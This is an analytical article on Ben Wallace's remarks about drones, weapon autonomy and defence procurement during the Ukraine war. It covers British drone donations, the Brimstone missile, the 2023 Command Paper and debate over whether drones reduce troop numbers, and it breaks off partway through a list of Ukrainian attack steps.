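# Ben Wallace on drones, autonomy and the military lessons of the war in Ukraine

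## Wallace in office and the drones Britain sent to Ukraine, 2022 to mid-2023

Ben Wallace is a British Conservative politician and former infantry officer who was the United Kingdom's defence secretary from July 2019 to August 2023. He started his army career in Germany at the end of the Cold War. He later worked for a few years at QinetiQ, a defence technology company, and spent three and a half years as security minister, as he told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022) inquiry. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, so Wallace oversaw British arms supply for the first eighteen months of the war. His view of drones grew out of both choosing weapons for the Ukrainian army and trying to modernise the British one. He said much less about drones in 2022 than he did later, and much of it was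 in asides. The defence plan of July 2023 set out the case for buying cheaper equipment faster, and his claim about how many soldiers an army needs once it has drones also came after 2022.

A drone, or uncrewed system (Wallace often says "unmanned"), is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no one aboard. An operator may steer it remotely, or it may partly guide itself. Many drones carry only a camera. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area until it or its operator finds a target, and it destroys itself in the strike. A long-range attack drone also explodes on arrival, but it usually flies to a target set before launch. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small drone that a pilot flies into the target while watching live video from its camera. Ukrainian forces use great numbers of FPV drones as cheap guided weapons.

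Autonomy is the degree to which a weapon finds, selects and attacks a target without a person deciding at each step. An uncrewed weapon is not necessarily autonomous. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone, for example, picks the target and steers the drone all the way to it. Some missiles that nobody would call drones select which tank to attack themselves, and Britain sent Ukraine one such type in 2022.

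### Pledges and deliveries

In *Defence Secretary statement to the House of Commons on Ukraine*, Wallace (2022) told MPs on 25 April 2022 that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had announced a further batch of equipment, including "high-tech loitering munitions for precision strikes". He gave no number, model or price for the munitions, but when answering questions that afternoon he said Britain had already supplied 5,361 NLAWs (a shoulder-launched anti-tank missile) and 104 anti-aircraft missiles, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

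Wallace gave a rough figure on 21 July, when he announced in the UK government's *UK to send scores of artillery guns and hundreds of drones to Ukraine* that Britain would send "hundreds of loitering aerial munitions" in the coming weeks, along with more than 1,600 anti-tank weapons. Again the ministry published no model, range or unit cost. The announcement also listed what Britain had already sent, from anti-tank missiles to helmets. The list included no loitering munitions, although Wallace had first mentioned them to MPs three months earlier. Some may have arrived by then, since ministers kept some supplies quiet, but their absence from the list is a reason to read the July figure as a promise of future deliveries.

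The largest drone package of Wallace's time in office followed a month later, when Johnson visited Kyiv on 24 August and pledged 2,000 drones and loitering munitions worth £54 million. That is an average of £27,000 each, though the package was very mixed. The UK government's *Prime Minister tells Ukraine "they will win" as he marks Independence Day* (2022) describes the loitering munitions as anti-tank weapons that Ukraine had asked for. It is unclear whether they included the hundreds promised in July, so adding the two figures could count the same weapons twice.

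The package also contained 850 Black Hornets, unarmed helicopters smaller than a mobile phone. A soldier launches one by hand to look around corners or over walls, and it sends back live video and still pictures. Learning to fly one takes under 20 minutes. It has a range of about two kilometres, according to The National's *UK and Norway donate Black Hornet microdrones to Ukraine* (2022). Johnson's office announced the drones without mentioning that Norway was a joint buyer. The Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Norwegian-developed drone to Ukraine* (2022) put the cost at up to 90 million kroner, about $9.3 million at the time, and said the money would come from a British-led fund to which Norway had contributed. That is just under $11,000 per drone, including spare parts, transport and training.

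On 27 August the government promised six underwater drones to look for Russian mines off the Ukrainian coast, three from British stocks and three newly bought. They work at depths of up to 100 metres. The UK government's *UK donating undersea minehunter drones to help Ukraine clear coastline* calls them "autonomous", though they use their sensors only to detect, locate and identify mines, leaving the Ukrainian navy to destroy them. British and American instructors were to spend three weeks teaching Ukrainian sailors to operate the drones and interpret their data. Wallace presented the gift as help for grain exports, which the mines were holding up. The ministry did not say how much the drones cost.

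The last drones Britain pledged in this period had a much longer range. On 15 May 2023, when President Volodymyr Zelensky visited the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at Chequers, Sunak's office pledged hundreds of attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres. The UK government's *PM welcomes President Zelenskyy to the UK* promised delivery "over the coming months", again without giving a model or a price. Britain announced these drones before delivering them, whereas earlier that month it had confirmed the supply of Storm Shadow, the first long-range cruise missile in Ukraine's arsenal, only after sending it.

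It is hard to establish how many of these drones reached Ukraine, and when. None of the five announcements confirms a delivery of drones. In July 2023, Oryx (2023), a website that tracks military equipment through open sources, published a list of British aid that included more than 850 Black Hornets, dated to before November 2022, "hundreds" of unspecified drones from early 2023, and hundreds of weapons with a range of 200 kilometres. But the list combined pledged and delivered equipment, so an entry doesn't show that the equipment arrived. Oryx also classed the 200-kilometre weapons as loitering munitions, while the government had called them attack drones, which suggests that these terms are used loosely. The list also included GPS-jamming equipment from May or June 2022 and, from early 2023, anti-drone equipment for electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio,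 navigation and radar signals).

Britain later promised Ukraine far more drones. In April 2026 the government pledged at least 120,000 within the year, sixty times the number in the August 2022 package, and it had delivered 25,000 by 8 September, according to the UK government's *UK pledges winter air defence package to boost Ukraine's defences*.

### What Wallace said about drones in 2022

In the Commons on 25 April 2022, Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked how to stop Russian artillery from flattening cities. Wallace replied that Ukraine needed guns with the same range as Russia's, then made the remark that best anticipates his later views. He said that on this battlefield "people had better move quickly once they have fired their guns", because "pretty cheap off-the-shelf unmanned aerial vehicles" could find them very quickly.

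A gun has to stop to fire, and firing reveals its position. Armies have long used radar to trace a shell back to the gun that fired it, and Wallace said in the same answer that Britain was looking at supplying such radars. A cheap drone with a camera gives a unit without radar a similar ability. Its operator sees the gun and passes on the position, and return fire lands within minutes unless the crew has already driven off. A gun that is slow to pack up is therefore a liability. Wallace said he preferred more mobile guns to the AS90, the British army's own tracked howitzer, but the objection he spelled out was that the AS90 weighs over 40 tonnes and is hard to haul across Ukraine.

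Two months into the war, Felicity Buchan, another Conservative, asked Wallace what lessons its first phase had taught. He answered that there would be many and that "I would not rush into that", according to Parallel Parliament. He explained that the Ukrainians were busy fighting and had little time to report back to their suppliers, and that nobody could understand what had worked without their account. His caution was sensible so early in the war, and it also applies to several things he said later.

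A fortnight later, on 9 May, the day of Russia's Victory Parade, Wallace gave his *Speech by Defence Secretary on Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* at the National Army Museum in London. Most of the speech accuses the Russian general staff of bad preparation, poor planning, neglecting equipment and corruption. He mentioned drones explicitly only once, "as an aside", saying that the sheer quantity of footage from Ukrainian drones suggested to him that the Russians lacked wider air defence and any system for countering drones. The inference is reasonable but weaker than it sounds, because Ukraine chose which videos to publish, and a drone that the Russians jam or shoot down early in its flight leaves nothing worth showing. The footage shows that many drones got through, but not what share did, which one would need to know to judge the defences.

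He also blamed Russian commanders for ignoring the recent war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He complained that Russia had sent even its most advanced tanks to war without effective protection, leaving crews to weld cages over their turrets. Azerbaijan had used drones to destroy Armenian armour in Nagorno-Karabakh, but Wallace did not mention them.

At the end of June, in *Defence Secretary Speech at RUSI Land Warfare Conference 2022*, Wallace (2022) said there would be "many more" lessons from Ukraine. He talked to an audience of army officers about ammunition, spare parts, electronic warfare, air defence and the range of enemy artillery, but didn't mention drones. The speech is evidence against reading his later statements back into 2022, because it was an obvious occasion to tell the army that drones were changing land warfare.

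By the autumn he was more emphatic. On 1 November he admitted to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Britain's armoured division was lacking in all sorts of areas. "At the moment, we are all very vulnerable to drones," he said. He argued that precise weapons had become so common that a force in plain view was in great danger, so the ability to find the enemy and to hide now mattered most. He had made this point about guns in April and now applied it to everything on the battlefield. He asked whether a modern division should have more long-range artillery and fewer tanks, or more air defence, and said he wanted to see new doctrine before deciding.

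In the same answer, according to the corrected transcript, Wallace described armies launching costly missiles "from really basic drones" worth a few hundred dollars each. He probably meant "at" rather than "from", because a drone that cheap could not carry such a missile. If so, he was describing what analysts call a bad cost exchange, in which the defender spends far more on stopping a weapon than the attacker spent on sending it. He gave no other figures. The Black Hornets that Britain had just bought cost many times as much as the drones he described.

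Russia had made the problem more acute by launching large numbers of Iranian-made drones at Ukrainian cities and infrastructure. Wallace told the peers that he heard "echoes of the V-1 rocket", the pilotless flying bomb that Germany sent against London in 1944, and he repeated the comparison in the Commons on 20 December (Parallel Parliament, 2022). The comparison is apt in that both weapons fly one way to a target set in advance. However, the V-1 was less accurate and could hit a city but not a chosen power station.

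Wallace saw Russia's purchase of these drones as a sign of weakness. He said Russia was running out of its own complex weapons and could not easily build more because so many of the parts came from the West. The UK government's *Defence Secretary oral statement on war in Ukraine*, his prepared text for 20 December, states that Iran had supplied more than 300 of the drones and that Russia intended to provide advanced military components in return. Iran also had supply problems. Wallace told MPs that some of the drones contained, he thought, 28 components from the United States, which had got there through smuggling or because they also had civilian uses (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

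Britain helped Ukraine counter the Iranian drones with advice and missiles. British specialists were helping Ukraine to coordinate its air defences and target the incoming drones, and Wallace said their knowledge had played a significant part in bringing some of them down. He also said, in the debate published on Parallel Parliament (2022), that nearly 1,000 surface-to-air missiles had been delivered to Ukraine in November. Seven weeks earlier he had complained to the Lords about expensive missiles and basic drones, but he had little else to give that winter that could stop a drone in flight, and the lives and power stations at risk were worth more than the missiles. His statement gave no price for the missiles or the Iranian drones, so it doesn't show how much more the missiles cost.

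### Brimstone and the choice of targets

The most autonomous weapon Britain is known to have sent in these months was Brimstone, a missile made by the European company MBDA. It entered British service in 2005 as an air-launched weapon for the Tornado strike aircraft. On 26 April 2022 the armed forces minister, James Heappey, told MPs that Ukraine would get it within weeks, and Wallace confirmed to Sky News that the Ukrainians would fire it "over the ground", as Forces News' *Ukraine will use Brimstone missiles 'over the ground', Defence Secretary confirms* (2022) reported. By 21 July the government was listing it among the weapons already sent.

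Justin Bronk, who studies air power at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, explained in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* how the missile finds its targets. The operators assign it a target grid, an area where it will look for enemy vehicles. After launch it needs no guidance from them, which is what soldiers mean by "fire and forget". The missile flies to the grid and searches for tanks or other vehicles. If the operators have fired several at once, the missiles communicate so that no two go for the same vehicle. Each then strikes the target it has found.

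In this sequence people choose the area, the kind of target and the moment of launch, and the missile then chooses the individual vehicle. Bronk judged that the first variant of Brimstone, which experts believed Britain had supplied, was the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon that the war had produced up to then. The judgement is sound on the definition of autonomy given above, because the missile finds, selects and attacks its target after the last human decision. The case against calling it *fully* autonomous is that the human decision tightly limits what the missile can attack. A missile with a range of a few kilometres has little time or space in which to go wrong, and the people who fire it should know what is in the grid. But if they are mistaken and a vehicle there is not the enemy's, nobody is watching who could call the missile off.

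On 25 April 2022 Stephen McPartland, the MP for Stevenage, where MBDA makes Brimstone, asked Wallace whether Ukraine would get the weapon. Wallace replied that he had no objection in principle. He said the early versions had a range of about 7 kilometres and were "not strategic". Earlier in the session Hilary Benn, a Labour MP, had observed that the old distinction between defensive and offensive weapons had largely disappeared. Wallace now proposed distinguishing tactical weapons, which affect the fighting at the front, from strategic ones, which reach deep behind it. He was worried about how Russia might respond to British weapons, which depends far more on their range than on how they choose targets. By May 2023 his government had sent Storm Shadow and promised drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, so Britain did not keep to his distinction for long.

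In June 2022, while Wallace was in office, the Ministry of Defence published a policy statement on artificial intelligence that opposed weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The wording allows the amount of human involvement to vary with the weapon and its use, so a missile confined to an area its operators have chosen could well satisfy it. Wallace did not connect the policy to Ukraine in his speech to the land warfare conference that month, in his evidence to the Lords in November or in his prepared statement of 20 December.

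When he did speak of autonomy, to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee, he said the ministry had not thought enough about smaller crews when it bought equipment. His examples were a supply ship that could sail with a tenth fewer people than the 115 first planned, and modern howitzers with a crew of two where the AS90 needed five. He also recalled Taranis, a stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft that British industry had built with ministry money. Guests at the launch could photograph it but not touch it, he said, and nothing happened afterwards because the Royal Air Force never said it wanted the aircraft. He guessed that the three services now had autonomous projects in double figures and wished someone would pool the money.

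Wallace also cited Brimstone in that session as an example of speed. While preparing the missiles for Ukraine, his officials had wondered whether the British army could use them in the way the Ukrainians might. MBDA and the vehicle maker Supacat put a launcher on a truck in about three months, which gave the army what Wallace called "very smart missile capability" with a range of roughly 12 kilometres. He suspected that if he had started from scratch, the third defence secretary after him would have been the one to tell the committee about it. The truck was only a demonstrator, and its first live firing was still up to a year away. More generally, he had found that equipment for Ukraine took him days or a few weeks to buy, while similar equipment for Britain took months or years. He admitted that buying fast had a drawback, since tests showed that some of what the ministry bought for Ukraine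 did not do what the makers had promised.

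## The July 2023 defence plan: cheaper weapons, bought and upgraded faster

On 18 July 2023, in one of his last appearances as defence secretary, Wallace presented Parliament with an update of the government's March 2021 defence plan. The update, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence’s response to a more contested and volatile world* (2023), is usually called the 2023 Command Paper. It is mostly about how the ministry recruits people, buys equipment and keeps it working. The ministry deliberately made no new commitments to ships, tanks or aircraft. It repeated Wallace's April 2022 warning against rushing to draw lessons from Ukraine, but added that it had to start adapting while the war was still going on.

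### From an "incubator" to the 80% solution

Wallace told the Commons that the war had become "an incubator of new ways of war", according to Parallel Parliament (2023). The two armies were changing their equipment as they fought, while some British programmes took decades. In such programmes, officials specify exactly what the equipment must do, and the manufacturer then spends years meeting the specification. By the time the forces receive the equipment, the enemy it was meant to beat has adapted. Wallace concluded that a "100% solution" could be obsolete at its launch and that 80% was often good enough, especially if soldiers could have it quickly.

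The rest was to come through spiral development, which means fielding equipment early and then upgrading it repeatedly. The Ministry of Defence said this would require buying simpler, modular platforms built on open standards, so that firms other than the original maker could upgrade them. It would also have to hold back part of the budget for improvements that nobody could yet specify. This money matters most, because without it the forces would be left with the 80% version.

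Wallace did not discuss which requirements might go unmet under the 80% rule. A drone with less range than planned is still useful, but one without protection against jamming may be useless at the front even if it meets every other requirement. Earlier in the same statement he had told MPs never to forget "the travesty of the Snatch Land Rovers in Afghanistan", lightly armoured vehicles in which roadside bombs killed British soldiers. He meant it as a warning about underequipped forces, but it also shows the danger of accepting equipment as good enough. The 80% rule is easiest to defend for cheap, uncrewed equipment, and drones fit that description better than almost anything else the forces buy.

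Wallace also announced maximum delivery times of five years for hardware and three for digital programmes. In the less strict written version, the Ministry of Defence said it intended to set these limits but would adjust its approach to the risk and complexity of each programme. It expected exceptional programmes in the Government Major Projects Portfolio to take longer, which exempted the projects most likely to miss the deadlines.

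Even five years is slow by Ukrainian standards. The Ministry of Defence's *Europe's largest drone testing centre opens in Swindon to boost defence innovation*, issued in June 2026, puts innovation cycles in current wars at weeks. If a cycle takes eight weeks, for example, about 32 fit into a five-year hardware programme and 19 into a three-year digital one. The comparison is a little unfair, since a Ukrainian workshop is usually changing the radio or software of an existing drone, whereas a British programme starts from nothing. The speed of upgrades after the first delivery would be a better test, but the ministry set no deadline for those upgrades.

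Wallace insisted that procurement was already improving. He said that since 2009-10 the average delay had fallen from 28% to 15% and the average cost overrun from 15% to 4%. In the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), Labour's Dan Jarvis wrote that 47 of the 49 major projects his government inherited were late or over budget. Both men may have been right, because average delays and overruns can shrink while nearly every project is still late or over budget.

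### AI and robotics in the plan

In his statement, Wallace said AI, quantum technology and robotics were "proving themselves vital on the battlefields of Ukraine", but he did not say how any of them was being used there. He cited them to support a promise that the ministry would invest significantly more than the £6.6 billion for research and development it had announced in 2021.

In the paper, the Ministry of Defence credited Ukraine with using the most advanced intelligence, surveillance and targeting software ever deployed, but did not name the software or measure its effect. In the British forces, AI would mainly support command, intelligence and supply management, and language models would draft letters and write code. Autonomous vehicles would carry supplies over the last mile, and uncrewed aircraft would fly alongside fighter jets. Small, cheap drones would gather intelligence and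 offer "new options for delivering effects", which presumably includes attack. None of these plans describes a weapon that chooses its own targets. The claim about quantum technology has the least support, because the ministry's examples were a computer it had bought in 2022 and some prototype sensors on trial, neither in Ukraine.

### Why equipment for Ukraine moved faster

Jack Lopresti, a Conservative MP, asked whether the plan would remove the barriers between British and Ukrainian arms makers. Wallace replied that he could not understand why the speed of Kindred, the operation that supplied Ukraine, "cannot be normal for us". He then partly explained it by pointing to assurance, the testing and certification that equipment must pass before British forces may use it. The Civil Aviation Authority requires a high level of assurance for flying drones over people in Britain, he said, but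 in war "some of those levels can drop".

Lower assurance means accepting that more things will go wrong. A drone may lose its radio link and fall on someone, stray into the path of an aircraft, or catch fire in storage. An armed one may explode too early. It may also not work, as Wallace had found with some of the equipment he bought for Ukraine. A Ukrainian soldier whose alternative is no drone has good reason to take these risks, but a passer-by under a test flight in England gains nothing from the flight and has not agreed to it. Wallace's explanation is convincing for flights over populated areas, but much weaker for flights over an empty range or for the months officials spend on a contract before anything flies.

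He acknowledged that assurance explained only some of the difference. The Ministry of Defence said deliveries to Ukraine had been fast because money and willingness to take risks had matched what senior leaders wanted. Its remedy was to involve regulators such as the Military Aviation Authority while a design was still being developed, and to replace several superficial checks with fewer, deeper ones. This would save time without necessarily lowering the standard.

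Manufacturers were still complaining about the rules in December 2026. Michael Martins, who runs a new trade group, Autonomous UK, said that firms could not routinely fly drones more than 2 kilometres beyond line of sight, according to Forces News' *UK falling behind in drone tech and more investment is needed*. He called that barely 4% of the depth of the "kill zone" in Ukraine, which implies a zone about 50 kilometres deep. His members would profit from looser rules, but a firm that cannot test a drone at the distance it will fly in war will discover its faults later, when soldiers are using it.

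### £100 solutions and £100 million threats

Wallace also told MPs that Britain was increasingly finding "£100 solutions that can stop £100 million threats in their tracks". He gave no example, but the nearest one in the Command Paper is roofing insulation. Ministry of Defence scientists had found ways to combine it with other materials available in Ukraine for use against Russian systems that had cost hundreds of millions of pounds to develop. The paper gives no further details, though insulation can hide heat from a thermal camera. If it was used that way, it protected targets rather than destroying Russian weapons. The sum is also the cost of developing a type of weapon, so it overstates what Russia lost each time the insulation worked.

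For an attack drone the calculation is simple if one successful drone is enough to destroy the target:

expected cost per target destroyed = price per drone ÷ share of drones that succeed

Wallace had told the Lords about basic drones worth a few hundred dollars, so this example assumes a price of $400. He gave no success rate, and the shares below are assumptions chosen to show the effect of jamming.

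| Conditions | Share that succeed | Drones per target | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little jamming | 50% | 2 | $800 |
| Heavy jamming | 10% | 10 | $4,000 |
| Jamming that the drone's makers have not yet answered | 2% | 50 | $20,000 |

The price of the drone is the same in each row, yet destroying the last target costs 25 times as much as destroying the first. That would still be a good exchange for a tank worth millions, but a poor one for an old truck worth $20,000. The attacker also needs 50 drones instead of two, and enough pilots to fly them. None of this matters with Wallace's own figures, because £100 drones sent against a £100 million target pay for themselves if one in a million gets through. His ratio is too large to help anyone decide which drone to buy.

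A drone's price also excludes the cost of keeping it effective. Lord Ashton, speaking about a House of Lords inquiry into the war, warned that drones are "not necessarily the cheap option", because they need a good deal of research and constant upgrades to cope with electronic warfare, according to Army Technology's *Lords defence committee hears lessons for UK from war in Ukraine*. A jammer drowns out the radio signal between the pilot and the drone. The drone's makers change the frequency or the software, and the enemy then finds and jams the new signal. Some makers connect the drone to its pilot by a long, thin cable instead of radio, and UK Defence Journal's *Plans to boost UK drone capability* lists this among the innovations the British government was studying. The share of drones that succeed therefore falls when the enemy adapts, then recovers after an upgrade. The best argument for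 Wallace's spiral development, though he did not make it in these terms, is that a cheap drone stays cheap per target only while someone keeps upgrading it.

### Electronic warfare and artillery

Wallace drew lessons that week about electronic warfare as well as drones. In the BBC's *Ben Wallace*, he spoke of its "power" as a decoy or a defence and said it was going up his list of priorities. The emphasis was reasonable. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness called the area around the battles in Ukraine the densest and most dangerous electronic environment yet seen, and said that nobody had contested Britain's use of radio in earlier expeditions.

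Wallace gave the BBC more figures about artillery than about drones. He said the army's standard 155 mm gun had had a range of about 22 to 25 kilometres for some fifty years, and the next generation would reach 60. He had decided to replace the old guns with the Swedish Archer. Artillery made up 35% of the British army at the end of the Second World War and about 8% in 2023, and he wanted to correct that balance. Drones help gunners correct their aim, and jamming cannot stop an ordinary shell in flight.

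### Objections in Parliament and the Defence Committee

John Healey, then Labour's shadow defence secretary, objected that the plan was late. It came 510 days after the invasion, by which time 26 other NATO countries had revised their defence plans or budgets, and Finland had finished its own review and joined the alliance. He said costs, not threats, had driven the plan, and pointed out that Wallace had failed to get the extra £8 billion he had said he needed to cover inflation. Much of the content, including the research money, the global response force and the strategic reserve, dated from 2021. Healey also asked how long the plan would last with Wallace leaving.

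Wallace answered that this was a refresh of the 2021 plan, not a full review. Governments of both parties had published many full reviews without real money behind them, he said, whereas his reforms would help regardless of the share of national income spent on defence. He said Finland reviewed its defences on a fixed timetable, so its speed was not a useful benchmark. He did not dispute Healey's list of old announcements. Paul O'Neill partly agreed with Healey on costs in RUSI's *Waiting for Godot?*, writing that bold promises of equipment would have been meaningless without new money and with an election approaching. O'Neill noted that the ministry had already committed to early fielding and spiral development in 2021.

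Another Labour MP, John Spellar, asked why Wallace had signed the contract to replace artillery shells only that month, when allied exercises had shown that Britain would run out within a week of a major war. Wallace replied that a supply chain has to be revived before a factory can deliver. When Britain tried to order more NLAW anti-tank missiles, it found that production of their optics had stopped ten years earlier. He had now placed a long-term order for shells worth half a billion pounds, and he added that stockpiles had been shrinking since about 1997. The need to revive supply chains explains why shells arrive long after an order, but it doesn't explain why Britain waited almost seventeen months into the war to place one. If anything, long production delays are a reason to order sooner. They also limit what Wallace's reforms could do, because a ministry that signs contracts faster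 still has to wait for suppliers to restart production.

Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, assessed the plan in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) on 5 September, after Wallace had left office. He called it "a series of long essays" with few decisions in it, and a "holding document" until the next government made some. His main criticism was that the ministry had listed its aims and activities without saying how anyone would know whether it had succeeded. The five- and three-year limits are partly an exception because the programmes that meet them can be counted, but the exemption for major projects makes a good result easier to report. *European Security and Defence* gave a more favourable assessment, saying that the measures could make the forces "more resilient and effective" over time despite the lack of detail.

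Freedman agreed with much of what Wallace had said about drones. He called their role "transformational" and told the Defence Committee that the war had begun with highly capable drones that could launch missiles, whereas armies now relied on very basic, expendable ones. But he still considered artillery the most important weapon on the battlefield. Drones had taken over some of the work of air forces because neither side could use its aircraft freely, and Western countries would have fought with far more air power. Retired Air Marshal Edward Stringer has since put more weight on the opposite danger, that people will ignore inconvenient lessons. UK Defence Journal's *Drones are reshaping warfare faster than doctrine adapts* reports him telling MPs that people are already "cherry-picking lessons that support cherished programmes" and proposing that an independent commission, rather than the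 ministry, evaluate the war. Freedman's caution is a good reason not to copy Ukraine's army, but Britain still needs defences against drones because its enemies will have drones whatever Britain buys.

### What Britain bought for its own forces

The ministry published a drone strategy in February 2024, six months after Wallace left. Al Carns, a Royal Marine who became a Labour defence minister, told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) that he left the military because it was not learning the lessons of Ukraine, particularly about uncrewed systems. Carns had a political interest in criticising the previous government, but he had also served in the forces during this period and seen how little had reached them.

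Labour's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised another £2 billion for autonomous systems, bringing the total to £4 billion, and recommended a centre for uncrewed systems that would begin operating by February 2026. Jarvis opened the centre's Swindon site on 12 June 2026 and promised new technology in weeks instead of the years it had once taken. The Ministry of Defence said it had spent over £450 million on uncrewed systems, including £300 million on research and development. The remaining £150 million or so covered everything else, including drones ready for troops to use.

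The Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June, according to the South China Morning Post's *Self-flying jets, drones, no-crew subs* (2026). The Ministry of Defence allots more than £5 billion to uncrewed systems over four years and leaves some spending after 2030 unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. This unallocated money resembles the reserve for upgrades in the 2023 paper, but the government presents it as a way to carry out its own review and does not credit Wallace. Healey, who had asked how long Wallace's plan would last, became defence secretary in 2024 and resigned in 2026. Wes Streeting had replaced Jarvis by September, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), making him the fourth defence secretary since Wallace. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones, considers the planned spending far too high.

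Britain was still buying few drones. In December 2025, in Westminster Brief's *Uncrewed Defence Systems* (2025), Carns put purchases at up to 5,400, rising to 8,000 in 2026. The Ministry of Defence says that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 a month, so Britain's purchases for 2026 would last Ukraine little more than a day. But Britain is not at war, and by Wallace's own argument stockpiled drones would soon be obsolete. Britain has a greater need for factories that can produce the latest design in quantity at short notice. In 2023 the ministry offered industry multi-year commitments on uncrewed systems "if possible", but in July 2026 RUSI's *Cost, speed and scale* (2026) reported that large drone contracts were still not coming through, making it harder for companies to expand.

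PoliticsHome's *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026) reported that by late November Carns, no longer a minister, was warning that Britain was falling dangerously behind. A day later Martin (2026), in *Drones Have Changed The Face Of Warfare*, asked whether battles inside the ministry were holding up progress. Autonomous UK put the share of the defence budget going to autonomous systems at 1.7%, the same share as £5 billion of the investment plan's £298 billion. A low share does not by itself prove neglect, since much of the appeal of drones is their low cost.

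James Heappey, who had signed the foreword to the 2023 paper with Wallace and by then worked for a defence manufacturer, blamed the Treasury for the limited investment. He said at the launch of Autonomous UK that he and his colleagues had thought their policy "really good", but that until somebody funds a policy "it is just words on a piece of paper", Forces News reported on 3 December.

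## Whether drones let fewer soldiers hold more ground

Wallace said on 18 July 2023 that cheap drones and highly accurate artillery "allow fewer people to cover or dominate more area", according to Parallel Parliament. He was replying to John Baron, a Conservative MP and, like Wallace, a former infantryman, who wanted an assurance that cuts to the army would stop. Baron said there was sometimes no substitute for boots on the ground, and that an army of 72,000 and falling was "simply not large enough, given our commitments".

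Wallace's evidence was a visit to the front in Ukraine, where he met the commander of a corps, a formation of several brigades that usually has tens of thousands of soldiers. The commander had nearly 1,000 cheap drones available every day and might have 80 or 90 in the air at once, which let him dominate ground "without necessarily having mass". Wallace did not say how long the commander's front was, how many soldiers held it or how many people kept the drones flying. Without those numbers, the example can't show that the corps needed fewer people than it would have without drones.

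Wallace immediately qualified the claim. He told Baron that somebody still has to take the ground, and that those soldiers need enough protection and equipment to hold it, or Russian forces will take it and kill them. He also said there was "no point pretending" Britain could have huge numbers without a defence budget to match. This is hard to dispute, since a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between more soldiers and better-equipped ones, whatever drones can do. But Baron had asked whether a small army was enough, and the budget argument only explains why Britain might have to accept one.

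Derek Twigg, a Labour MP, told Wallace later in the session that perhaps his biggest legacy was cutting the army by 10,000, which Twigg believed had seriously weakened the forces. Wallace answered Twigg's question about air defence but did not mention the cut. If Baron's figure of 72,000 was the army's size after the cut, it had lost about one soldier in eight. The government announced the cut in its March 2021 plan, eleven months before the invasion, so the drones Wallace saw in Ukraine cannot have been the reason for it.

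### Watching, striking and staffing

"Covering" ground means watching it, and "dominating" it means being able to hit whatever moves there. An army could do both over a larger area and still need as many people as before.

The case for drones is strongest for surveillance. If each drone the Ukrainian commander had in the air occupied two people, and crews worked in three shifts, keeping 85 drones up would take 510 people a day. That is a very small part of a corps, and they would see far more than 510 sentries could. Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, visited Ukrainian brigades, assault units and drone regiments in 2025. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), he called the ability to keep the battlefield under observation the most transformative element of the war.

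Drones also let Ukraine strike across a wider area, though the operators Watling observed could see far more targets than they could hit. He described a belt of about 30 kilometres along the front in which Ukraine could systematically attack Russian forces. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian surveillance found 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front, compared with 470 on the southern part of the front alone in May 2023. Earlier tank losses may explain some of the fall, and Russia has since used more armour, but driving a tank near the front had clearly become very dangerous.

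Neither ability necessarily makes the army smaller. Soldiers have to fly, arm and repair the drones, and others have to guard against the enemy's. Watching a field also doesn't stop people from walking into it, especially in bad weather, when many drones can't fly. Russian soldiers exploit this by advancing in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheeting away from their bodies to mask their heat. They settle close to Ukrainian positions and disrupt the supplies going to them. Watling said Ukraine's shortage of recruits had left its defences open to these tactics, and recommended a large influx of new soldiers.

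Ukraine has as much experience with drones as any country and still needs more infantry, which counts heavily against the idea that drones can replace soldiers. But its experience also partly supports Wallace, because its thin line has prevented large Russian breakthroughs, and it is hard to see how so few soldiers could have done that without drones. Drones have helped an undermanned army survive, but that is a poor reason for another army to plan on having too few soldiers.

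### The people around each pilot

Watling and a RUSI colleague, Robert Tollast, examined the staffing claim in a November 2026 RUSI paper, *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*. It concludes that drones (uncrewed aerial vehicles, or UAVs) change a battalion's structure, training and logistics without reducing the number of people it needs. They used interviews with Ukrainian commanders and data from the war, according to Forces News' *Drones are unlikely to reduce the need for military personnel*. They considered how a typical British light infantry battalion of 561 people could use drones to find the enemy, attack, intercept other drones and carry supplies.

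Tollast told Forces News that some elite operators really had killed 300 Russian soldiers, but that none of them worked alone. Such a pilot relies on specialists in radio frequencies who know which antennas to use, people who understand concealment, and others who dig the team's position. The digging matters because, as Watling found, a reconnaissance drone team may have up to 1.5 tonnes of equipment, and it can't drive off quickly once Russian forces locate its signals. Planning a flight takes still more people. According to RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike*, published in April 2024, planners need surveys of radio signals, weather data, intelligence on enemy air defences and knowledge of where other drones are flying. Some of this information is highly classified, which is one reason the paper recommends putting most types of drone in a specialist unit.

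Enemy drones also divert soldiers from the fight on the ground, because some have to watch the sky. The best-organised Ukrainian infantry fight in sections of seven, with a commander and two teams of three. When a section holds a position, one team watches the sky, which leaves four soldiers to face the enemy on the ground. At that ratio, it takes about twelve soldiers to keep seven facing forward. When the section moves, one soldier in each team watches the sky. Even when three soldiers clear a trench, one covers the way ahead, one throws grenades and one watches the sky.

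Attacking takes many more people. Watling described a method that some of Ukraine's more successful units use over five to ten days:

1. They survey the area, shooting down Russian reconnaissance drones so that their own can fly.
2. They cut the area off by striking the guns behind it and using drones to lay mines on its supply routes.
3. They attack the positions inside, then keep FPV drones overhead so that the defenders dare not move.
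4. They suppress the defenders with artillery, jamming and guns mounted on ground robots.
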